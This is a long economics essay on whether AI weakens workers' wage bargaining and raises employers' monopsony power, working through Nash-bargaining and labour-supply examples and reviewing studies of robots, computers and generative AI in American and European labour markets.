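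The effect of better robots on wages depends heavily on how easily robot-made goods can replace goods made by people. In the 2020 draft, the two were perfect substitutes, and an improvement in robots lowered wages. The *Online Appendix* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) to the published paper treats them as imperfect substitutes, so cheap robot output makes human work more valuable. In a version with this assumption and a delay before new robots start producing, an improvement in robots raises wages slightly. Another version adds skilled workers who operate the robots, and their pay rises much more than that of the workers whom robots can replace. The threat of automation is present in all these versions, and workers end up with lower pay than before only if its effect outweighs the gains from higher productivity.

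The model is also mainly about vacancies, whereas many people worry that AI will replace them in a job they already have. Leduc and Liu tried a version in which firms automate existing jobs. It fitted the data much worse and made unemployment and vacancies move together, which they do not usually do. That result is a reason to prefer the vacancy version for the United States between 1985 and 2018, but it is a weaker guide to a technology that a firm can introduce into an occupied job without buying a machine.

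Leduc and Liu also looked beyond the fitted model by comparing 15 American industries from 2001 to 2019. They used the price of computer equipment to measure the cost of automation, and combined it with consultants' estimates of how much of each industry's work machines could do. According to the Progress.org summary, when computers became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in the industries with greater potential for automation. The pattern held when they accounted for unions and offshoring.

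This agrees with the model's prediction about job creation. However, the outcomes in the summary are vacancies, unemployment and the ratio between them, not wages. An industry that uses many computers might also expand when they get cheaper because its costs fall, with no change in anyone's bargaining position. Data from fifteen industries and a single national price series cannot separate these explanations.

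*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) examined wages directly, using an American household survey and an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. Pay was lower in occupations under greater threat, and experience added less to it. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. The formula predicts this, because AI reduces the wage by β(y − c), which grows with the bargaining weight. But occupations that machines could easily take over differ from others in many ways. Some of their work had already gone to machines or to other countries, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of those losses.

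### How many workers bargain over pay?

All of this assumes that workers and employers bargain. Robert Hall and Alan Krueger tested that assumption in *Evidence on the Incidence of Wage Posting, Wage Bargaining, and On-the-Job Search* (2012) by surveying American workers about how they got their current or most recent job. About a third had bargained over pay before accepting. Almost a third had known exactly what the job paid when they first met the employer, which suggests a posted wage. The rest fit neither description neatly, including some who learned the pay late in the process and accepted it without discussion.

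Bargaining was more common among educated workers, who hold many of the office and professional jobs that AI can affect. The Nash formula may therefore fit the workers most exposed to AI better than the average worker. The German survey by Caldwell, Haegele and Heining also supports using the formula, since most firms in it were willing to bargain. But many workers never bargain, so AI cannot lower their pay by weakening their position in a negotiation.

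Such a worker isn't necessarily safe. If AI lets a firm that posts wages manage with fewer people at a given wage, the firm can post a lower wage or advertise fewer jobs. It has to weigh the saving against the applicants and staff it would lose. This calculation differs from the Nash formula, and the gap between the worker's output and the cost of AI isn't enough to determine the result.

### Do outside options change wages in practice?

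The Nash formula also predicts how wages respond to the worker's fallback, b, and this is easier to test. Each extra dollar of b should raise the wage by 1 − β, or 60 cents in the example. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller tested this using four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. Because benefits are only part of b, they calculated that standard bargaining models implied a smaller response, of 24 to 48 cents per dollar of benefits. Wages rose by less than one cent, and the data ruled out an increase of more than three cents. The result was no different for low-paid workers or for people hired out of unemployment.

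This is a serious problem for the left-hand wage column in the table above. Few people with a steady job would quit to live on benefits, so under the outside option principle a more generous benefit should not affect their pay, and it didn't. Hall and Paul Milgrom had argued in 2008 that the believable threat in wage talks is to delay agreement, so unemployment has limited influence on the wage. Leduc and Liu take their values for the bargaining weight and unemployment benefit from that paper, but in their model the fallback has the full influence that Hall and Milgrom doubted. If employers' fallbacks work as workers' do, AI that costs more than the current wage may have little effect on pay.

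Better jobs elsewhere seem to raise workers' pay. Sydnee Caldwell and Oren Danieli, in *Outside Options in the Labor Market* (2024), measured individual German workers' options by the range of jobs that similar people held. Workers with more options earned more, and differences in options explained part of the pay gap between men and women, mostly because commuting and moving were harder for women. A threat to leave for a better job is far more believable than a threat to quit without one, because the worker would be better off carrying it out. An employer's threat to use AI is believable in the same way when AI can already do the job well for less than the current wage.

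### What protects workers who are costly to replace?

Evidence on employers' fallbacks is scarcer, but some comes from cases where a worker dies unexpectedly. Jäger and Jörg Heining's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022) studied such deaths at small German firms. The remaining workers' pay rose, especially in the same occupation as the person who had died, and the effect was greater where few outsiders had the right skills. If firms could easily hire a replacement, a death should not affect what the remaining workers earn. These firms' fallback had got worse, which benefited the colleagues who could fill the gap.

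Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar found something similar in *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019). When an American firm obtained a valuable patent, its workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. The gains went mainly to workers in the top half of the firm's pay scale and to those who had been at the firm since it applied for the patent. Kline and his co-authors concluded that these workers would have been the hardest to replace.

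The qualities that make a worker hard to replace with another person may not make that worker hard to replace with AI. Knowing a firm's clients and past decisions makes an experienced employee harder to replace with a newcomer, but it offers less protection once the firm has recorded that knowledge in a form that AI can use. Any remaining switching cost adds to c. If moving one job to the $20 AI costs the firm $20,000 and the firm expects 4,000 hours of work from it, the effective cost rises by $5 an hour to $25. The wage is then $19 instead of $17 in the Nash formula, and $25 instead of $20 under the outside option principle.

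Much of that protection disappears if the firm can spread the switching cost over many jobs. A system that costs $1 million to set up adds $250 an hour if it replaces one person for 4,000 hours, but only $2.50 an hour if it replaces a hundred people for 4,000 hours each. A manager could therefore believably threaten to build it when negotiating with the whole department, but not when a single employee asks for a raise.

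## Does AI raise monopsony power in the strict sense?

A firm that posts one wage for everyone does not bargain, so AI's effect on the wage it pays depends on the labour supply curve it faces. In the running example, the firm must offer 10 + 0.1L dollars an hour to attract L workers. Without AI, it employs 100 people at $20 an hour, and the last worker hired adds $30 an hour in revenue. Suppose AI can now do the work equally well at an effective cost, c, of $22 an hour.

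The firm replaces some workers with AI even though AI costs $22 an hour and the wage is $20. Employing the hundredth worker adds $29.90 an hour to the wage bill, because the firm must also pay everyone else slightly more. The firm therefore gains by cutting the wage, letting some people leave and giving their work to AI. It stops when the marginal cost of a worker, 10 + 0.2L, has fallen to $22, at 60 workers and a wage of $16.

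The firm also expands. It adds AI until the revenue from one more worker-equivalent, 40 − 0.1 × (workers + AI), falls to $22 as well. That happens at 180 worker-equivalents, of which AI supplies 120.

| | Without AI | AI at $22 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 100 | 60 |
| AI, in worker-equivalents | 0 | 120 |
| Hourly wage | $20 | $16 |
| Marginal revenue product | $30 | $22 |
| Wage as a share of marginal revenue product | 67% | 73% |
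| ε | 2 | 2.7 |
| Total worker rent, per hour | $500 | $180 |
| Revenue left after wages and AI, per hour | $1,500 | $1,980 |

Pay and employment fall, and so does monopsony power as economists measure it. A one per cent pay cut is now 16 cents and drives away 1.6 of the 60 remaining workers, or 2.7 per cent. Because ε has risen from 2 to 2.7, the wage is a larger share of the marginal revenue product, which has itself fallen.

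The rise in ε comes from the shape of this particular supply curve. A firm that uses both workers and AI hires until the marginal cost of a worker, w × (1 + 1/ε), equals c. Rearranging gives

w = c × ε/(1+ε)

If ε is the same at every wage, the wage is always the same share of marginal revenue product. With ε fixed at 2, the firm would still pay 67 per cent of marginal revenue product, which is $14.67 out of $22. Kline doubts that real supply curves have a constant elasticity, since it implies that some people would work for almost nothing. He thinks it more plausible that ε falls as pay rises and the firm runs out of people to attract. If so, a firm that cuts pay faces a higher ε, as in the example.

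Either way, pay falls because the firm demands less labour. AI caps the value of an additional worker at $22, so the firm wants fewer people at any given wage. Pay would also fall without monopsony. If employers took the wage as given, AI at $22 would cut pay from $25 to $22. Substitution does not by itself raise monopsony power. A researcher who looked only for a widening gap between pay and marginal revenue product would miss the $320 an hour in rent that workers lose here.

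A posted wage, unlike one set by the Nash formula, also does not fall just because the firm could automate. In this example, AI at $32 would change nothing, and pay falls only once AI costs less than $30 and the firm starts to use it. Employers that take the wage as given would not automate until AI cost less than $25. This difference is why *Monopsony and Automation* (2023) concludes that monopsony encourages automation. A wage floor can reverse some of this automation, because hiring another worker then no longer raises everyone else's pay.

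### Do workers now respond less to pay?

AI could still raise monopsony power by changing the supply curve itself. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) tested for this using the online profiles of American workers in knowledge-intensive industries. It estimated how strongly a firm's advertised pay affected whether its workers left, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared occupations by the share of tasks that language models could do or speed up. Firms may raise pay because they expect people to leave, so the study used only the differences in pay that could be predicted from how well each firm paid people in other occupations.

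Quits became less responsive to pay, and the elasticity of labour supply to the firm (ε) fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the most exposed fifth, it fell from 10.3 to 5.9. If firms use all of the power this gives them, the wage falls from 91 to 85 per cent of marginal revenue product.

The result looks less specific to AI when the estimates for the least exposed fifth are converted in the same way. There ε fell from 3.7 to about 2.7, which lowers the wage from 79 to 73 per cent of marginal revenue product, also a drop of about six percentage points. Exposed workers started with a much higher ε, so it could fall a long way without lowering their pay more than other workers'. A cause common to all these occupations may therefore explain much of the change. The "before" period includes the post-pandemic hiring boom, and earlier studies that Azar and colleagues cite found that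 quits respond less to pay when jobs are scarce.

Azar and colleagues say their findings do not require an independent rise in monopsony power. Weaker demand for exposed tasks, choosier employers or difficulty moving into other work could all produce the same pattern. The study is good evidence that ε has fallen for office workers, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason, and it cannot separate the possible channels.

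### Fewer employers competing for the same people

AI could raise monopsony power by reducing the number of firms that are hiring. In the model of Caldwell and colleagues, each extra employer a worker knows about tends to raise ε, because the worker has another place to go if pay falls. In the model behind the concentration formula, a firm's ε is the market-wide elasticity, η, divided by the firm's share of employment.

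Suppose ten firms of equal size hire from a market where η is 0.5. Each has a tenth of the jobs, so ε is 5 and the wage is 83 per cent of marginal revenue product. If four of them automate the work and stop hiring, the other six each have a sixth of the remaining jobs, so ε is 3 and the wage is 75 per cent of marginal revenue product.

Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, builds a full model of this possibility. Firms first decide whether to automate a job or advertise it. Those that advertise then set wages, and workers choose among them based on pay and personal taste, such as how they feel about the commute. Firms that automate stop competing for workers, which lowers wages at the others. This is a rise in monopsony power in the strict sense, though it partly limits itself because hiring becomes more profitable for the firms that still do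 it.

The model also implies that firms automate too much, because a firm keeps everything a machine earns but only part of what a worker adds. Suppose a worker would add $30 an hour and earn $20, leaving the firm $10. If automating the job would earn the firm $12 after costs, it prefers to automate, even though the worker produces far more. Balmaceda still finds too much automation after counting what displaced workers could get elsewhere and how much they valued the job itself. Generative AI in this model helps people work, so excessive automation also leaves too few jobs in which to use it.

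More monopsony power reduces automation in this model. If the firm could pay $16 instead of $20, it would make a $14 profit from employing the worker and would no longer automate. In the running example, more monopsony power increases automation because the firm replaces workers one at a time, and each departure lets it pay the remaining workers less. Balmaceda's firms decide whether to automate a job before they set its wage, so they compare the total profit from a worker with the total profit from a machine. Which model fits better probably depends on whether AI takes over a whole type of job or only some of the positions in it.

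Some evidence suggests that exposed workers have fewer other jobs to move to. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million American workers to study whether firms that adopt generative AI need fewer junior staff. Azar and colleagues count it among the studies that found larger employment effects on junior workers. In Azar and colleagues' own data, direct moves from one job to another fell in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, by more than a quarter of their earlier level. These findings fit the argument, but workers can change jobs less often without becoming less sensitive to pay.

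Concentration could also rise if firms that use AI well grow at the expense of those that do not. In the market above, if a firm's share of jobs grew from a tenth to half, its ε would fall from 5 to 1. Veldkamp's *AI and the Future of Labor Markets* tracks employment at about 3,000 German firms and concludes that AI is not yet displacing jobs, but its data end in 2021, before most firms had access to generative AI. Azar and colleagues found that pay for exposed work fell about twice as much at firms with more than 250 employees as at those with fewer than 50. That might reflect large firms' power over pay, but large firms may also have adopted more AI. The claim that AI adoption concentrates labour markets still rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

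### Displaced workers looking for the jobs that remain

People who lose work to AI will compete for other jobs, and whether this gives employers more power depends on how the supply curve moves. In the running example, suppose twice as many people want to work for the firm at every wage, but nobody will accept less than $10. Without AI, the wage would fall from $20 to $17.50. With AI at $22, the wage stays at $16. The firm employs 120 people instead of 60 and uses less AI, and ε is still 2.7.

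Workers do worse if the newcomers leave everyone with poorer alternatives. Suppose the number of potential workers is unchanged, but each would now accept $2 an hour less. The firm then has to offer only 8 + 0.1L, so it employs 70 people at $15. ε falls to 2.1, which lowers the wage to 68 per cent of marginal revenue product. In this example, displacement therefore raises monopsony power when it makes people willing to accept lower pay, but not when it only adds to their number.

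Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, gives a reason to expect AI to leave workers with poorer alternatives to their current jobs. Using GPT-4o's ratings of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations, Fan found that AI mostly affects occupations that need similar cognitive skills. If AI can do an analyst's work, the most obvious alternative jobs are often exposed as well. In Fan's model, workers recover only about 20 per cent of their wage losses by changing occupation.

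That estimate is based on how Americans responded to earlier automation. It measures moves between occupations, not how many people would leave a single employer that cut pay. Lower wages after displacement also do not show that monopsony power has risen, because wages fall even in the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where every firm takes the wage as given.

### Pay set individually by algorithm

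The firm in the example pays everyone $16 partly because it cannot tell who would accept less. Kline contrasts this with a firm that knows every worker's outside option and tailors pay to it. An algorithm with data on people's commutes, past applications and responses to earlier offers might bring an employer closer to doing this.

With perfect information and AI at $22, the firm would hire everyone whose outside option was below $22 and pay each person just enough to stay. It would employ 120 people at wages from $10 to $22 an hour. The average wage would still be $16 and employment would double, but workers would lose their $180 an hour in rent.

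A less precise algorithm would help some workers and hurt others. If it could identify only the 30 people who would work for $13 or less, the firm would pay them $13. It would offer everyone else $17.50, because it could raise their wage without also raising pay for the first 30. Those 30, who have the worst alternatives, would lose $3 an hour, while the other existing workers would gain $1.50. Average pay would fall only slightly, so a study of averages could easily miss these gains and losses.

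None of this requires a change in how readily workers leave at a given wage. The algorithm lets the firm use more of the power it already has, as does software that helps a firm find its most profitable single wage. Caldwell and colleagues describe how a personnel manager could estimate ε by offering randomly chosen wages and counting how many people accept. Employers who now set wages at round numbers could profit from doing this. These are theoretical arguments about what better information would allow, and firms would still have to deal with workers who resent unequal pay for the same job.

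### Easier job search and more portable skills

AI could also weaken employers' power by helping workers find better jobs. In Caldwell and colleagues' model, part of ε comes from workers noticing a firm because it pays well. A tool that searched every vacancy and ranked the results by pay would strengthen that effect and show each worker more employers. It could also correct workers' mistaken beliefs about what other firms pay. Caldwell and colleagues cite a model by Simon Jäger and co-authors in which firms underpay by more when more of their workers don't know about better offers.

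This argument concerns what search tools could do, and the effect may be modest. Easy access to many employers did not make workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sensitive to pay, and better information does not shorten commutes.

Workers who find a vacancy still need to get an offer. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) summarises several studies of AI-written applications. In one, AI help with cover letters brought applicants more callbacks but made the letters a poorer guide to how good the applicants were. Another found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, without necessarily improving their interview results. If employers stop trusting applications, good workers may find it harder to turn vacancies into offers. These studies measure applications and callbacks, so they do not show whether ε has changed.

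Skills that many employers value should raise ε because they make it easier for workers to leave. Fan estimates that cognitive skills transfer between occupations more easily than manual ones, which should help the office workers whom AI affects most. Skill in using AI may be portable too. Azar et al. found that new hires who listed such skills on their profiles had starting pay about 8 to 9 per cent higher than comparable colleagues. But the skills are self-reported, and the premium may partly reflect ability. Starting pay also fell in the groups of jobs where these skills became more common, so the advantage of learning them early may not last.

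### Worse jobs without more monopsony power

Fahn and colleagues describe how workers can lose rent without being replaced and without a change in ε. In their model, the employer sees results but not effort. Suppose a job produces $40 an hour when the work succeeds and nothing when it fails. A careful worker always succeeds, at a personal cost in effort equivalent to $20 an hour, while a careless worker succeeds half the time, at a cost equivalent to $5 an hour.

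If the firm pays only for success, it has to offer $30 to make care worthwhile. A careful worker is then $10 better off after effort, and so is a careless one, who collects $15 on average, so the worker has no reason to slack. If the worker's outside option is worth $6 an hour, the job includes $4 of rent. The firm keeps $10, compared with $9 if it accepted careless work for a flat $11.

The central assumption is that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. Suppose it cuts the cost of the worker's effort to $3 for careless work and $19 for careful work. Carelessness is now more tempting, so the firm would have to pay $32 to get careful work and would keep $8. It can get careless work for $9 and keep $11, so it switches. The worker's pay falls from $30 to $9 and the rent disappears. The value of the output minus the cost of effort falls from $20 to $17,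 although it would have risen to $21 if the firm had stayed with careful work.

The firm can also lose. If the worker's outside option were worth $8 instead of $6, the firm would still switch, but its profit would fall from $10 to $9. It might prefer that nobody used AI but be unable to prevent it. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of firms bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, while employees at more than 90 per cent of firms used personal ones for work.

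In an extended version of the model, good jobs become less profitable, so firms advertise fewer of them. Unemployed people then take longer to find work, which worsens everyone's outside option and makes bad jobs even more attractive to employers. Total employment falls under some conditions. Fewer openings could also lower ε, as in the argument about vacancies. But the original loss of rent has a different source. The worker earned that rent because the employer could not observe effort, and would have earned it even if a small pay cut had made every worker leave.

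Fahn and colleagues support their assumption with studies of writing, customer service and taxi driving in which AI helped weaker performers most. Those studies compare different workers, but the model needs a comparison between careful and careless work by the same person. The model predicts that where workers have poor alternatives, performance pay should shrink and pay differences within the same job should narrow, which researchers could check. It leaves out AI that monitors workers. An employer that could observe effort could demand careful work for $25 instead of $30, because $25 covers the $19 of effort and the $6 outside option. The worker would then lose the rent even if the job stayed as demanding as before.

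## What did robots do to employers' power over pay?

Factories have used industrial robots for decades, while employers have had generative AI for only a few years. Researchers have data on robot installations by industry in many countries since 1993, and local economies differ greatly in how much they depend on those industries. This makes robots the best-studied precedent for what AI might do to employers' power over pay.

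### The threat of robots in German factories

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, tested whether the possibility of automation alone lets employers pay less. Germany suits this question because it is a leading user of robots, yet only about 7 per cent of its manufacturing plants had any in 2018, so many workers who might have feared being replaced by a robot worked at plants without one.

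The study first compared workers' pay with their marginal revenue product, using the method Yeh and colleagues applied to American factories. Between 1997 and 2018, workers received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in at the average German plant and 89 cents at the median plant.

Byambasuren then measured how exposed each district was to robots. For each industry, the measure multiplies the nationwide growth in robots per worker by the industry's share of local jobs. A district with many car workers scores highly when German carmakers install robots, even if its own plants install none.

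German firms may buy robots because business is good, which also affects pay. To separate the effect of robots from that of good business, Byambasuren used only the part of German districts' exposure to robots that could be predicted from robots in Spain, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Purchases in those countries are more likely to reflect better robots than conditions in a particular German district. The main estimates cover only the car industry, because the foreign figures did not predict German exposure well enough when other industries were included.

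Across Germany as a whole, robots had no detectable effect on the gap between marginal revenue product and pay. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about half a cent per euro for each extra robot per thousand workers. But it compares one year with the next, so it could miss a slower effect. Robots had no detectable effect on employment or wages either.

Byambasuren found an effect only when splitting the data by region, union coverage and type of work at once. Among routine workers in East German districts with low union coverage, an extra robot per thousand workers raised the ratio of marginal revenue product to pay by 0.05. For a routine worker at the national average ratio, pay would fall from 77 to 75 cents per euro of marginal revenue product.

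There are good reasons to expect an effect in this group. East Germany has fewer and smaller employers, and its workers are reluctant to move west. Collective agreements covered 35 per cent of workers there in 2018, compared with 48 per cent in the west. But the three-way split produces twelve groups, and twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would give at least one false positive nearly half the time.

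The instrument (the foreign robot figures) is also weaker for these districts. It scored about 15 on a standard test of strength, below the score of about 22 needed to keep the likely bias under a tenth. The estimate was no longer reliably different from zero in a check that added robots from other industries. It doubled in another check, which assumed that eastern and western plants turn inputs into output in the same way. Wages also did not fall detectably in this group, so the ratio may have risen because workers became more productive.

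The East German result therefore merits further research, but it is too fragile to support a policy or a forecast about AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the bargaining formula and with Arnoud's finding that the threat of automation lowered American pay more where unions were stronger. The difference may arise because a German agreement often sets pay for a whole industry in a region, so a single employer cannot use the threat of a robot to push pay below the agreed rate.

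Two other pieces of evidence suggest that any effect of the threat was modest. Employers' power over pay in German manufacturing fell between 1997 and 2018, most sharply after 2009, even as robots spread. A threat can also sometimes raise pay. Byambasuren cites research by Cavounidis and co-authors on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, when motor trucks arrived in the early 1900s. Young people avoided the occupation because it seemed doomed, so employers had to pay more to those who still entered it.

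### Robots where employers already had power

Employers' existing power over pay may also encourage them to automate. *Monopsony and Automation* presents a model in which a monopsonist that replaces one worker can also pay the others less.

The firm in the running example would therefore buy a machine that does the work for $27 an hour, even though it pays its workers only $20, while a firm that took a $20 wage as given would not buy it.

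In the model's simulations, an advance in robotics could eliminate more jobs either where employers are powerful or where the labor market is competitive, depending on how much the limits of the technology varied from place to place. If robots become able to do a new task at $27 an hour, the monopsonist uses them but the competitive firm does not. At $15, both firms use them, and the job losses may even be larger in the competitive market.

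The study therefore used data on 722 American commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. It measured each zone's exposure to robots between 1990 and 2015 much as Byambasuren did, using the spread of robots in five European countries and the local mix of industries in 1970. It then compared zones by how concentrated employment was among local employers in 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

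On average, one more robot per thousand workers reduced employment by about 2 per cent and hourly wages by about 2.5 per cent. The study compared a zone more concentrated than three-quarters of the others with one more concentrated than only a quarter. The fall in employment was about 60 per cent larger in the more concentrated zone, and the fall in hourly wages was 35 per cent larger. Unemployment rose by a similar amount in both kinds of zone, but more people in concentrated zones stopped looking for work. That fits the idea that displaced workers there had few other employers to try.

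The evidence that robots do more harm in concentrated markets is stronger than the evidence that monopsony is the reason. Nobody has data on how many robots firms in each zone bought, so the study could not check whether powerful employers automated more. Concentration is also a poor guide to employers' power over pay, and Byambasuren found almost no correlation between the two across local markets in Germany. Concentrated markets are often small, and a small town may suffer more from any shock because it has fewer other industries. The study controlled for population but did not allow the effect of robots to vary with population.

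### Did automation target well-paid jobs?

Robots can also reduce pay by eliminating jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that employers have the strongest incentive to automate these jobs. Suppose a factory pays $30 an hour, perhaps because of a union contract, to someone who could earn $20 elsewhere. If the factory replaces that worker with a machine that does the job for $27, it saves $3 an hour and the worker loses $10. The economy as a whole loses $7, because it spends $27 to free up labour worth $20 elsewhere.

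To measure how often this happened, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They then estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016. In each of 49 industries, they took the part of the fall in labour's share of income that robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery could explain, and assigned it to the groups that did the industry's routine work.

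Acemoglu and Restrepo's first method compared workers within each group. If a group lost an extra 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, wages in the lower part of the group fell by about 16 per cent relative to other groups. Between the group's 70th and 90th percentiles, they fell by 25 to 30 per cent. At the very top, they fell by about as much as at the bottom. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the 16 per cent to weaker demand for the whole group, and the extra loss higher up to the disappearance of jobs that had paid unusually well. A few of the best jobs survived because machines could not do them.

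The second method tracked which jobs people left. It used several measures to identify jobs with high rents: what they paid similar workers, how much pay people lost after being laid off from them, and how rarely people quit. Groups more exposed to automation left such jobs in larger numbers. Across both methods, the central estimate is that automated jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Losing this premium accounted for about a fifth of the relative fall in exposed groups' wages.

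Comparing the two methods also indirectly tests whether employers used the threat of automation to cut pay. The model assumes that a job keeps its premium until a machine takes it, but employers who could win pay cuts just by threatening to automate could have removed the premium and kept the worker. The first method would pick up such cuts, whereas the second counts only moves between jobs, so large cuts in the jobs that survived should make the first estimate much larger than the second. The first method gives 28 to 37 per cent and the second 19 to 45 per cent. These overlapping ranges suggest that workers lost their premiums mainly by losing the jobs, though they leave room for some effect of the threat, and neither method would detect a cut spread evenly across a whole group.

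Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. They calculate that the inefficient choice of jobs to automate cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains. This last estimate is less secure than the wage results because it applies a 30 per cent cost saving, taken from industrial robots, to every kind of automation. It also depends heavily on the size of the lost premium. With a premium of 20 per cent, the loss cancels 60 per cent of the gains, and with one of 50 per cent, automation would have made the economy less productive.

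None of this requires monopsony power to rise. A factory worker who loses a $30 job and takes one at $20 is much worse off even if the labour supply curve facing each employer hasn't changed.

### Did computers widen the gap between output and pay?

Computers are closer to AI than robots are, but the evidence on them is mixed. In *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, Kirov and Traina (2023) estimated that pay at American factories fell from 100 per cent of marginal revenue product (the revenue added by one more worker) in 1972 to 50 per cent in 2014. The gap between the two was strongly associated with information technology, but its growth was unrelated to increases in local employer concentration.

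Kirov and Traina found that the gap grew because marginal revenue product rose faster than wages, not because wages stagnated, so their result does not mean that computers cut pay. The bargaining formula can produce the same result. If a computer raises the output of the $25 worker in the earlier example from $40 to $50 an hour, the wage rises to $29, but its share of marginal revenue product falls from 63 to 58 per cent. The worker is better off, even though employer power would rise by this kind of study's measure.

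The trend is also in doubt, since Yeh and colleagues found that employers' power at American factories fell for a long time before its recent rise.

Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, estimated workers' bargaining weight directly by measuring how much of a rise in their productivity reached their wages. At listed American companies, the weight fell from over 30 per cent in the 1980s to 15 per cent in the 2010s. It also fell substantially in France, where Mengano had much more detailed data on workers. French firms that used more information technology gave workers a smaller share, but the gap between them and other firms stayed fairly stable, so technology explains little of the decline.

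The pattern across occupations supports the same conclusion. Mengano found that between 1996–2003 and 2011–2018, the bargaining weight of people doing abstract work, such as professionals and managers, fell from 32 to 18 per cent. For routine workers, whose jobs were the easiest to automate, it fell only from 12 to 9 per cent.

If the threat of automation had been the main cause of the fall in workers' bargaining power, workers in routine jobs should have lost the most. An employer who can buy a machine at a fixed cost has no need to pay more when a worker's productivity rises, so the threat would appear in Mengano's data as a fall in the bargaining weight. Workers in routine jobs did start with little bargaining power to lose, but that cannot explain why workers in abstract jobs lost so much.

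### How does AI differ from robots?

AI affects different people than earlier automation did. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, groups in the middle and lower middle of the American wage distribution lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016, while people with postgraduate degrees lost very few. AI can do much of the office and professional work that earlier automation did not, and the people who do that work still have more bargaining power to lose than routine workers. Suppose AI could do a job for $10 an hour less than the value the worker adds. With Mengano's latest French figures, the Nash formula implies an hourly pay cut of $1.80 for a worker in an abstract job and $0.90 for one in a routine job.

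Robots also spread slowly. Byambasuren cites a study of Dutch firms by Bessen and co-authors in which automation took five years to displace workers. Slow change gives people time to retire, retrain or move into other work, and spreads the losses more widely. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, exposed groups bore only about 40 per cent of the effect of lost tasks on basic wages, because they competed for other groups' work and pulled down pay there too. Chatbots have spread much faster, often through the personal subscriptions reported in the survey that Fahn and colleagues cite. This lets an employer see early which parts of a job AI can do, although using a chatbot is not the same as replacing a worker.

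The cost of switching matters most to whether an employer can credibly threaten to automate. An employer has to buy a robot, install it and often rearrange the production line around it, so small firms outside the car industry could seldom make that threat. With AI, a software supplier can pay much of the development cost once and sell the result to thousands of employers. Each firm still has its own switching costs, which could be high where mistakes are expensive. Where these costs are low, many workers who never had reason to worry about robots would face the threat, and their other potential employers would be able to make it too.

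## Is AI weakening workers' bargaining position now?

Lower pay in jobs exposed to AI would not by itself show that workers have lost bargaining power, because pay also falls when employers want less of the work. In the earlier example, the wage of a worker who adds $40 an hour fell from $25 to $21 under the Nash formula once AI could do the job for $30. Without AI, the wage would also fall to $21 if weaker customer demand reduced the value of the worker's output to $30. But the worker's share of the output falls from 63 to 53 per cent when the employer gains a substitute, and rises to 70 per cent when demand drops.

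A convincing test would therefore compare pay with output among people who keep their jobs. It would also compare workers at firms that could use AI but have not started with similar workers at firms that cannot, perhaps because their clients' confidentiality rules forbid it. A shortage of other jobs would hurt both groups, so if pay fell further at the firms that could use AI, the threat of automation would be the most likely reason. Researchers seldom have data this good. Most studies since 2023 measure employment or average pay across whole occupations, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of that threat from a fall in demand.

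### Low hiring and weak pay growth in Europe

In a speech in Dublin on 13 October 2026, Philip Lane said that AI had not yet changed labour market trends, according to a WinFuture article that drew on a Reuters report. He was discussing why European wages had not caught up with inflation, which was running at about twice the European Central Bank's 2 per cent target. He suggested that wage growth might be slow because firms were hiring few people, which left workers less able to demand raises. He also said that AI's potential to replace some kinds of worker could weaken their bargaining position, hold back wages and reduce labour's share of income, though the article's headline left out the "could".

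European pay growth is weak. The ECB's wage tracker, which combines collective agreements in nine countries, puts negotiated pay growth at 3.2 per cent in 2025 and 2.3 per cent in 2026, with bonuses spread over twelve months, according to The Brussels Times' *Euro area wage growth weakens despite statistical rise in 2026 figures*. With inflation near 4 per cent, a 2.3 per cent raise would reduce real pay.

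Factors other than AI can explain the slowdown, though. Collective agreements often last more than a year, so unions probably signed many of the current ones before inflation rose. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *ECB wage tracker shows muted pay pressure despite war inflation*, described the slowdown as in line with predictions and attributed the inflation to the Iran war. The tracker also combines occupations that AI can affect with those it can't, so it can't show whether pay growth has slowed most where AI can do the work.

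### Fewer jobs for young workers

American data show more clearly which workers are losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how far language models could do their tasks.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with. They had 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025.

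Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent across the whole sample. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving.

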